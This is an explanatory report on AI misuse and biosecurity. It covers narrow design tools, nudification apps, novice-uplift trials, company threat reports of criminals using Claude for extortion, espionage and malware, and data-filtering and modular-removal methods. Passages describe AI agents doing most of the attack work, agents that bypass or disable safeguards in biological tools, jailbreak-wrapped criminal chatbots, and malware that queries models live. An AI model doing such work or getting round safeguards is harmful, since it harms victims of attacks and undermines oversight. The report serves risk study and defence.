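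The 23% rated Red should not be applied to all 1,131 tools, because the 57 assessed were the state of the art. The rating concerns what a tool could contribute to misuse, and several tools were rated Red for abilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine developers also want these predictions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict immune escape and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The ratings may also partly reflect openness, since the assessment considered each tool's maturity and availability as well as its capabilities.

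So far, the index's ratings cover only the tools available in 2025, and the field is changing faster than the index. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to the same review, which gives a slightly lower total of 1,107. Most of the 57 advanced tools had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment. RAND is developing an observatory to track new tools continuously. It will offer public summaries, fuller assessments for trusted governments and a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools.

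Once a developer has released a tool as open source, nobody can recall it. Zakaria adds that many of these tools need only modest computing power and public data, so export controls on advanced chips, which might slow the training of a large language model, may not affect them. Refusals and content filters, which chatbot developers rely on heavily, also suit these tools poorly, because a tool that takes in one protein sequence and returns another has no conversation that could reveal the user's intent. Some developers have trained biological models to refuse queries about dangerous viruses or left pathogen data out of training. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards on specialised biological and chemical tools tend to lag behind those on general-purpose systems, and that many have not been thoroughly tested.

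*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that a growing number of companies sell biological design through a web page or programming interface while keeping the model itself private. This may prevent some misuse, but it can also leave outsiders knowing less about what the models can do.

A person who wants help with dangerous biology may therefore face more safeguards in a mass-market chatbot than in a specialised tool that is better at the task, so a narrower model is not necessarily safer.

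### Tools whose purpose is the harm

Design tools are meant for medicine, but a "nudification" app has one function, which is to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Some of these apps may contain a model trained only for that task, and others may be single-purpose products that run on a general image model, but the harm to the person in the photograph is the same. Restricting the app to its one function protects nobody, because that function is the misuse. The user needs a picture of the victim but no particular skill.

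Michael McNamara, who helped steer the EU's ban on "nudifier" apps through parliament, said that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women", according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote. Yet the scandal that preceded the ban involved a general-purpose system. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the decision to global outrage earlier in the year over sexualised images of real people that users had obtained from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The scale of the outrage suggests that the harm is widespread, but it does not establish the number of apps, users or victims. Nor does it show how much of the harm comes from dedicated apps and how much from general systems with weak safeguards, which would be the most useful figure for comparing the two.

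According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), members of the European Parliament asked for a ban on nudification tools in March 2026, negotiators agreed on it in May, and it became part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27. The ban began to apply on December 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* places its three provisions in Article 5 of the AI Act, which covers prohibited practices.

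The ban's scope reflects the Grok episode. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the agreed text forbids companies to put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or without reasonable measures to prevent such material. The text also applies to deployers, those who put a system to use. The rule on purpose covers dedicated apps, while the rule on safety measures can also cover a general image generator whose maker never intended the harm.

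The EU banned nudification apps but only required safeguards for image generators, because banning the apps sacrifices almost no legitimate use, while banning image generators would sacrifice much of it. By December 5 the ban had applied for three days, too short a time for any evidence of whether it works.

### General models operating specialised tools

Biological tools have been hard to use, which has given them a protection against misuse that nudification apps lack. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, lists what a user may need to do: choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, type commands, write scripts, interpret technical output and connect several tools into one process. Relatively few people are good at both the biology and the programming this requires.

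General-purpose models are getting better at running specialized design tools and at helping people with design work. Mythos 5 ran protein-design tools without human help at least as well as skilled operators, and Anthropic's protein designers say working with the model made parts of drug design about ten times faster. In Sandbrink's terms, this is how a tool that raised the ceiling on what a few experts could do becomes available to more people.

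However, Anthropic was testing its own model on medical problems, and independent results are less striking. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven leading general models working as agents. In the first part, many of the models scored at or near 80% when asked which tool suited a given function, such as designing a protein. Every model did worse when the question described a realistic project and the model had to work out what the project required. Refusals do not explain the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

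In the second part, the agents had to use two tools on simple practice tasks. One tool predicts whether changes to a virus will help it evade immunity, and the other designs proteins. The agents could use the tools, but most could not do so every time, and success depended on the protein. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes in working on their own.

Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail the request contained, to imitate users with different levels of expertise. Extra detail helped on some tasks but not reliably on all of them. If an expert's instructions do not consistently work better than a beginner's, the need for expertise is a weaker barrier to misuse than it used to be, although neither user could count on success on these tasks.

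The two sets of results may differ because of how the tests were set up. Anthropic gave one very strong model the tools it needed, whereas Lee and colleagues made their agents navigate a tool's code. Their tasks were also deliberately basic and covered only the first steps of using a design tool. The expertise barrier seems to be falling, but not to have disappeared for the models and tasks that RAND tested.

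Closed-weight models, which only their developers can run or modify, often refused or were stopped by a filter, especially when a task involved viral proteins. A general model can therefore restore some of the protection it removes. Safeguards inside the specialised tool look weaker. Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that these are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The danger of a specialised tool thus increasingly depends on which general model someone connects to it. A person who pairs an open-source tool with an open-weight model may face no effective safeguard in either.

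Most safety evaluations test one tool at a time rather than such pairings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the risk of a whole process. A tool rated Amber because only specialists can run it might need a different rating once an agent can run it for anyone.

### How far narrowness and difficulty still protect

Still, narrow models are arguably the smaller problem. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, describes specialised military models as having "a defined and limited capability". Advanced general-purpose AI, by contrast, could give many unmonitored people a vast range of capabilities at low cost.

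A model built for one task does have fewer harmful uses. Nobody can use MegaSyn to defraud a pensioner or break into a hospital's network, and a regulator has only a short list of possible abuses to check. No one can draw up a complete list for a model that takes on whatever task its user describes. But one of a narrow model's few harmful uses can still be terrible, and we can infer very little about the severity of the worst use from the number of uses. The risk also varies among narrow models. Half of the 57 advanced biological tools needed no immediate action, and software that spots faulty components on a production line is about as harmless as any AI. A narrow model's risk seems to depend more on its task than on how narrow it is.

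The argument that these models are safer because they take skill to use has weakened faster. It was sound for MegaSyn in 2020 but never applied to nudification apps. For biological tools, it now holds only if the user lacks access to a capable general-purpose model. Even then, it applies only to beginners. A trained virologist can already run these tools, and an increase in the maximum possible harm matters most when experts like this use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly enables novices. If experts are the greater concern, the difficulty of using these tools offers little protection.

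The stronger reply to alarm about design tools is that someone still has to physically make what they design. Sandbrink distinguishes kinds of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down. An AI assistant might pass on small undocumented adjustments to a laboratory procedure, since someone could put them into words, but probably not the manual skill of using a pipette well. Laboratory robots may eventually make that skill less necessary. Belfer Center researchers likewise attribute the risk to the combination of advanced models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, and consider lower barriers the most immediate danger.

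Building a designed organism or protein usually requires synthetic DNA, and the companies that make it can check orders for dangerous sequences, whichever AI system produced them. Design tools make this check harder because they may produce harmful sequences that don't resemble any on a screening list. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening can now detect some AI-modified sequences, and that screening will have to keep changing as design tools improve.

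## How much general-purpose models help people who mean harm

Tests with the safeguards off show what a model can do. A person who wants to cause harm with it still has to ask for the right thing, notice when an answer is wrong, and do whatever the model cannot. Researchers have studied how much AI helps in practice by giving novices a hard task and comparing those who had AI with those who did not. AI companies have also begun to publish what they know about the criminals and spies who used their models.

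### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked on their devices. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, of the kind whose shells Dyno Therapeutics alters for gene therapy.

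Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

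The trial's preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the lead was wider and statistically significant, but that comparison excludes people who gave up. AI users also got their cells growing about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

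Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial would have missed a doubling of a novice's odds of completing the core tasks about two times in three, and a tripling about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect. The trial better supports the conclusion that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices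 into competent virologists within eight weeks.

The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain restricted materials, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one process. It was harder because they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance, which left less room to shape the findings.

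The participants' records contain possible reasons why the models helped so little. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group started requesting materials sooner than the internet group but didn't request the right ones more often. Heavier users of AI did no better than lighter users at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Sandbrink's point about manual skill, since a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

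### The same models, at a desk

Novices did far better when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

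The different results are more likely due to the tasks than the models, since Zhang and colleagues' participants also used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models up to Opus 4. A language model can write the answer to a question for a novice to copy, but in a laboratory task the novice still has to do the hardest part by hand. On the questions, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so some novices must have overruled good answers or failed to draw them out.

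The desk trial also has weaknesses that could exaggerate the effect. Ten participants answered most of the written questions. Some participants had experience testing AI models, and a few found questions from two of the sets online. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time. These weaknesses don't seem large enough to account for all of a fourfold gain.

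The two trials are therefore compatible. By mid-2025, AI could give a beginner much of a trained biologist's knowledge but little of the practical ability. How much danger that adds depends on what was stopping people before. Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist and the relevant protocols and still failed in the laboratory, so better answers alone might not have been enough for the group to succeed.

### An older trial of hacking

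There is much less evidence on novice hackers. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta study, novice and skilled attackers attempted a simulated four-phase attack with and without a language model. The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, a gain of 22%. Skilled attackers completed 6% fewer on average with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice using the model finished all four phases within the hour allowed. The researchers also warned that their study design could have biased the comparison.

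That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because in 2024 the model gave advice and a person carried out the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over a whole simulated network by itself. When a model can do that, a novice's hacking skill matters much less than whether they can access the model and get it to start an attack. Nothing comparable has happened in wet laboratory work, where a person still has to handle the cells.

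The biology trials are becoming outdated too. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview two months later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, states that tests had clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company can no longer give that assurance for its current models. The finding about wrong DNA sequences has probably dated fastest, because it concerns what the models knew, while the finding about manual skill should last longer.

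### Extortionists, spies and a lone hacktivist

Volunteers in a trial have no real victims and little reason to persist. The best evidence about people who do mean harm comes from the reports AI companies publish after banning accounts.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to automate nearly every part of a series of extortion attacks. Claude helped choose which data to steal and calculated ransom amounts from the victims' financial records, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards* reports that the attacks targeted 17 organisations in one month, with some ransom demands above $500,000.

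In the November case, a group that Anthropic suspected of working for a state used Claude Code for espionage. Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the training company AI CERTs, which also notes that some researchers urged caution because outsiders had little chance to check the account. Ten months later, Anthropic reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

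The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are four of its hacking cases.

| Who | Result | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records stolen from one North African agency | Helped at every stage, from finding targets to sorting stolen data |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data stolen from about 200 customers of a single software company | Nearly all of the work in that theft |
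| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; personal data taken from an education company and a government agency | Searched for new software flaws around the clock |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Helped write the attack tools and managed other AI agents |

The hacktivist's campaign is the clearest sign of uplift, because one person did what Anthropic believes would previously have taken a team. That person also built a search engine for people affiliated with a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. But Anthropic's comparison is a judgement. Unlike in Cambridge, there was no control group to show what the same person would have managed in those months without AI.

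Most of the attacks used familiar means, such as stolen passwords and software that the victims had not updated, and Anthropic found that none depended on an entirely novel technique. Models now do work in parallel and at machine speed that once took several skilled people, so attackers can target victims who were not worth the effort before. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from what they stole. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so the share of work a model did is a poor guide to the damage.

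Google's researchers describe a similar trend. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents. Two companies with different customers and methods have therefore reached much the same view, although both sell security products or services and stand to benefit from that view.

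### Propaganda, fraud, surveillance and weapons

Outside hacking, the results are more uneven. A model can produce large amounts of propaganda, but people may not read it. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and Anthropic found little sign that real people had engaged with them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns on social media, and most of the posts OpenAI identified drew little or no response.

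A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached an audience mainly because it had a radio station. The operator used Claude, a general-purpose model, to write scripts, draft staff contracts requiring loyalty to the president, score employees' articles, and advise on whom to dismiss. A tool that only wrote articles would have left most of that work to people. People still do some of the work in such operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America in which local employees wrote much of the published research themselves, apparently unaware of who employed them.

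Scammers have found general models useful for similar reasons. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a network in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. A single chatbot could help with all of them. The real measure of uplift would be how much more money the network took because of the chatbot, but the bans do not reveal this, and victims rarely know whether a person or a model wrote to them.

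A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform is designed to cover all three national networks and roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished platform because it runs on local models.

Weapons developers have achieved less with general-purpose models so far. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to work on guided rockets, and test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, since the group came back within hours to ask why. Another group, in Russia, reached the stage of running drone-swarm software in simulations and on real circuit boards. In Anthropic's weapons-development cases, the users already had the hardware and expertise but lacked programmers, whom a general-purpose model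 can replace much better than it can replace a factory.

Anthropic's five biology cases are harder to classify and may not count as misuse under a strict definition. All involve working scientists, several with links to state programs, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu in mammals. The researcher was using some of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The trial in Cambridge provides very little evidence about people like these, who already have laboratories and the skills to use them. If experts are the greater worry, the absence of large gains among novices is only partly reassuring.

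### Writing malware

Making attack tools is the most common form of cyber misuse that Anthropic has recorded. It studied 832 accounts it had banned for such misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. The figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and malware may be easier to recognise than a request to summarise a company's public web pages before an attack.

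In 2025 most of the help seemed to be ordinary programming. Russian-language groups tried to refine programs that steal passwords or give an intruder control of a computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI saw no evidence at the time that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were fitting AI into their existing routines instead of inventing new ones.

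Within a month, though, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware in active use that relied on AI to change its behaviour while it ran. Some of it gets new code from Gemini during an attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). Because such malware depends on Google's model, it may fail once Google disables the account it uses.

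In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first. By September Anthropic was reporting that the Chinese-speaking group's automated searches had found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a single month. The group had tested some of its findings only in its own laboratory, and a possible flaw is not yet a successful attack. Even so, OpenAI's October 2025 reassurance about its own models is not a reliable description of the field now.

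The Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild any program that had been detected. This change is less spectacular but may matter more, because detection has long slowed attackers by forcing them to spend time writing new tools. If a model can replace a tool in hours, most of that delay disappears.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building spyware, but its safeguards worked less consistently on other parts of the project, and the user received help with engineering and testing. Anthropic saw no live operations run through Claude.

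Uplift also depends on what a person could already get without the model. Criminals could buy malware before chatbots could write it, so an unskilled person who obtains an ordinary password stealer from a chatbot may mainly save time and money. A skilled group gains more from a model that searches continuously for unknown flaws. Anthropic concluded from the 832 accounts that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk users. According to Anthropic, they now differ in orchestration, meaning how well they combine models and tools into a system that can run an attack.

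### Chatbots sold to criminals

WormGPT is the best-known chatbot marketed for crime. The first version appeared on criminal forums in 2023, and the security company SlashNext reported that it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Its seller advertised that it would write fraudulent emails and malware without refusing. Other sellers soon adopted the name.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold as WormGPT. They traced one to Grok and the other to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had given mainstream models altered instructions and charged for access, rather than training a criminal AI themselves.

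The chatbots sold only for fraud that researchers have traced are general-purpose models with a criminal label, and their abilities come from the companies that trained them. They are single-purpose products in the same sense as a shop's chatbot. Anthropic (2025) describes other criminal services that also fit this description, including a romance-scam bot that ran on AI models and an AI-powered store for stolen payment cards.

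Sellers in this market also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. An advertisement for a powerful criminal chatbot is therefore weak evidence that one exists, and counting advertisements would overstate the threat.

### What the incident record misses

Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, so they can't show how often people misuse Claude or what share of attempts succeed. They also include only people whom Anthropic caught. A careful attacker who split the work among ordinary-looking accounts would be missing, so the cases may make misusers look clumsier than they are.

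Each company sees mainly what happens on its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform and that a single operation may use several AI models. OpenAI might see a request to translate a message while another company's model writes the malware. A provider usually can't follow the operation once the output leaves its service, and it sees nothing when somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The Malian platform used local models, and Anthropic learned this only because the platform's builder had asked Claude for help.

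Investigators who start from the victims can supply some of the missing evidence. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on misuse of Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which can examine an attack whichever model the attacker used. But finished code rarely contains proof of who or what wrote it, which is presumably why Google said only that it "believes" AI had helped with the zero-day exploit.

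Counts of software flaws do not depend on any one AI company, but they cannot isolate misuse. If the number of known flaws doubled in a year while attackers kept exploiting the same share of them, the steady share would sound reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws would also have doubled. Such a count would not show whether the attackers had used AI, and it would exclude attacks that need no flaw, such as those that start with a stolen password.

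In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of distillation, or illicit copying. It credits the models' safeguards in cybersecurity, and that may be right. But attackers had at most a few months with Fable 5 before the report's period ended, because Anthropic was still testing its safeguards in June 2026.

Nobody keeps a similar record for task-specific systems, and this is the most serious gap in the evidence for comparing general and narrow models. A chatbot company has accounts and conversations, and a team to investigate them. Somebody who downloads a protein-design tool leaves no such records, and the maker of a nudification app has no reason to report its own customers. Nearly every case in the companies' reports involves a general-purpose model because those are the models the companies sell and monitor. The reports are strong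 evidence that people misuse general models in many ways, but they cannot show that narrow models are misused less.

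## Narrowing what a model learns

Researchers can test the effect of narrowness more directly by building a narrower model and measuring which capabilities it has lost. They have tried selecting the training data, confining a subject to one part of the network, erasing the subject after training, and extracting a small specialized model from a large general one. *Position* (2026), a paper on hard limits to model capabilities, distinguishes such controls on data and learning from filters around a finished system. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, which people can run without the filters.

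### Leaving material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training data.

The filter began with a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Software searched the training data for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation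 used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had failed to learn with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They showed no loss on general tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology.

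The filtered models also resisted learning the missing kind of text when the researchers trained them on it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on harmless encyclopedia text did not affect the filtered models, but it undid some of the earlier safeguards, so a company adapting a model to its own documents could remove one by accident.

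These were small models even in 2025, and the researchers stopped improving the unfiltered one once it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio. The benchmark's questions test whether a model has learned facts, not whether it could work out a missing fact from the ordinary biology it still has or help somebody whose experiment has failed. A much stronger model might do both. People have also restored some removed knowledge by further training, or supplied it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model relying on a search tool probably adds little for an attacker who could use the same tool directly. They also see an advantage in supplying knowledge this way, since a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users.

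Filtering makes a model less useful mainly by removing harmless material by mistake. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. The rest was harmless, and much of it was presumably biology that would have made a model more useful to students and doctors.

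Filtering individual tokens out of training data, rather than whole documents, keeps more of the useful material. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Because they could not train models large enough to be dangerous, they used medicine to represent the hazardous subject and biology to represent the neighbouring subject worth keeping. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did.

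The effect of filtering grew with model size. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, despite the worry that a model has to know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

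The experiment also shows how much help a broad filter could take away from ordinary users. Some of the medical questions were common search engine queries, and the filtered model's answers were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. This loss hardly matters when the filtered topic is only a stand-in, but a developer who defined "dangerous biology" as broadly would withhold help from many patients to hinder a few attackers.

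O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the results. The published evidence on filtering therefore comes almost entirely from models far smaller than the ones people use.

Evo 2, the genome model, is an exception because its developers filtered the training data of a model scientists actually use. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. NVIDIA, which helped develop it in versions of 7 and 40 billion parameters, says the training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. Sorting this data should be easier than sorting web text,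 because genome databases normally record which organism a sequence came from.

The exclusion worked, at least at first. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a paper on governing such models, notes that it weakened both Evo 2's modelling of human viruses and its predictions about them. This affects vaccine developers as much as people who would misuse the model. The effect may not be permanent, since viral genomes are widely available and someone who can modify the model could train it on them.

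### Confining a subject to a removable part

A filtered model has the same gaps for everyone. If a developer wants one version that can discuss advanced virology with a vetted laboratory and another that cannot, it has to train two models, which is extremely expensive for the largest ones. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to train one model and remove its knowledge of a subject later.

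An ordinary network spreads what it learns across all its parameters, which makes it hard to remove one subject. For each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each parameter so that the model predicts that text better. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying these nudges by a mask, usually made of ones and zeros, that depends on the text. If the text is about virology, the zeros cancel every nudge outside a chosen region, so only that region learns from it. Deleting the region after training should remove what the model learned about virology.

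Shilov and colleagues improved the method and tested it on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parts. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

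The main advantage of masking is that it tolerates bad labels. When a filter misses a document, the whole document stays in the training data. In a masked network, the reserved region soon becomes the part that responds most to biology, so an unlabelled biology article mostly changes that region. The researchers measured this with a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, the part of the model they kept performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

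When trained on Wikipedia, the masked model lost more biology knowledge than a model trained with only biology articles filtered out, and kept more chemistry and medicine than one trained with those subjects filtered out too. Restoring its biology to the level of an ordinary model took 350 training steps, as many as for the more strictly filtered model, compared with 50 for a model whose biology the researchers had erased after training. Masking took about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

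Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. They trained a model of 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of the same research, describes how each of the four modules can be turned on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

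Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. They trained a small model on children's stories. With the module for stories about aliens left in place, the model scored 0.99 on those stories. With the module for stories about deadlines removed, it scored 0.61 on that subject, slightly lower than the 0.65 of a model never trained on such stories. Even perfect removal does not bring the score near zero, because a story about a deadline is mostly ordinary English, so a low score means that the model has lost what was specific to the subject.

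On the realistic data, deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, with little effect on anything else. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times the computation. When the researchers labelled only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. The pattern held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between models with and without a module widened as the models grew, although the largest sizes had only one run each.

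GRAM has little direct effect on a model's usefulness. The model's general ability stays close to that of an ordinary model, though it needs up to 10% more active parameters in the layers that hold the modules. The developer also has to choose how strictly to separate the subjects. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the shared part of the network also learned from about half of the specialist batches, because excluding it from all of them makes the model worse at the specialist subject even with the module on.

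It remains unclear whether the subjects that matter most can be separated at all. Roland and colleagues took their cybersecurity text from research papers, kept ordinary code in the shared part, and measured how well the model predicted more such cybersecurity text. A model could do badly on that measure and still use its ordinary debugging skills to find flaws in software. Removing that ability might mean removing most of its programming skill, which few developers would accept. Virology is a better candidate for separation because more of it consists of facts that aren't needed for other subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, and it has not used GRAM in its production models.

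If GRAM did work at full scale, it would make vetting more effective. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a jailbreak of the public version could unlock everything that model can do. If the module were deleted from the public version, a jailbreak would unlock much less.

### Erasing knowledge afterwards

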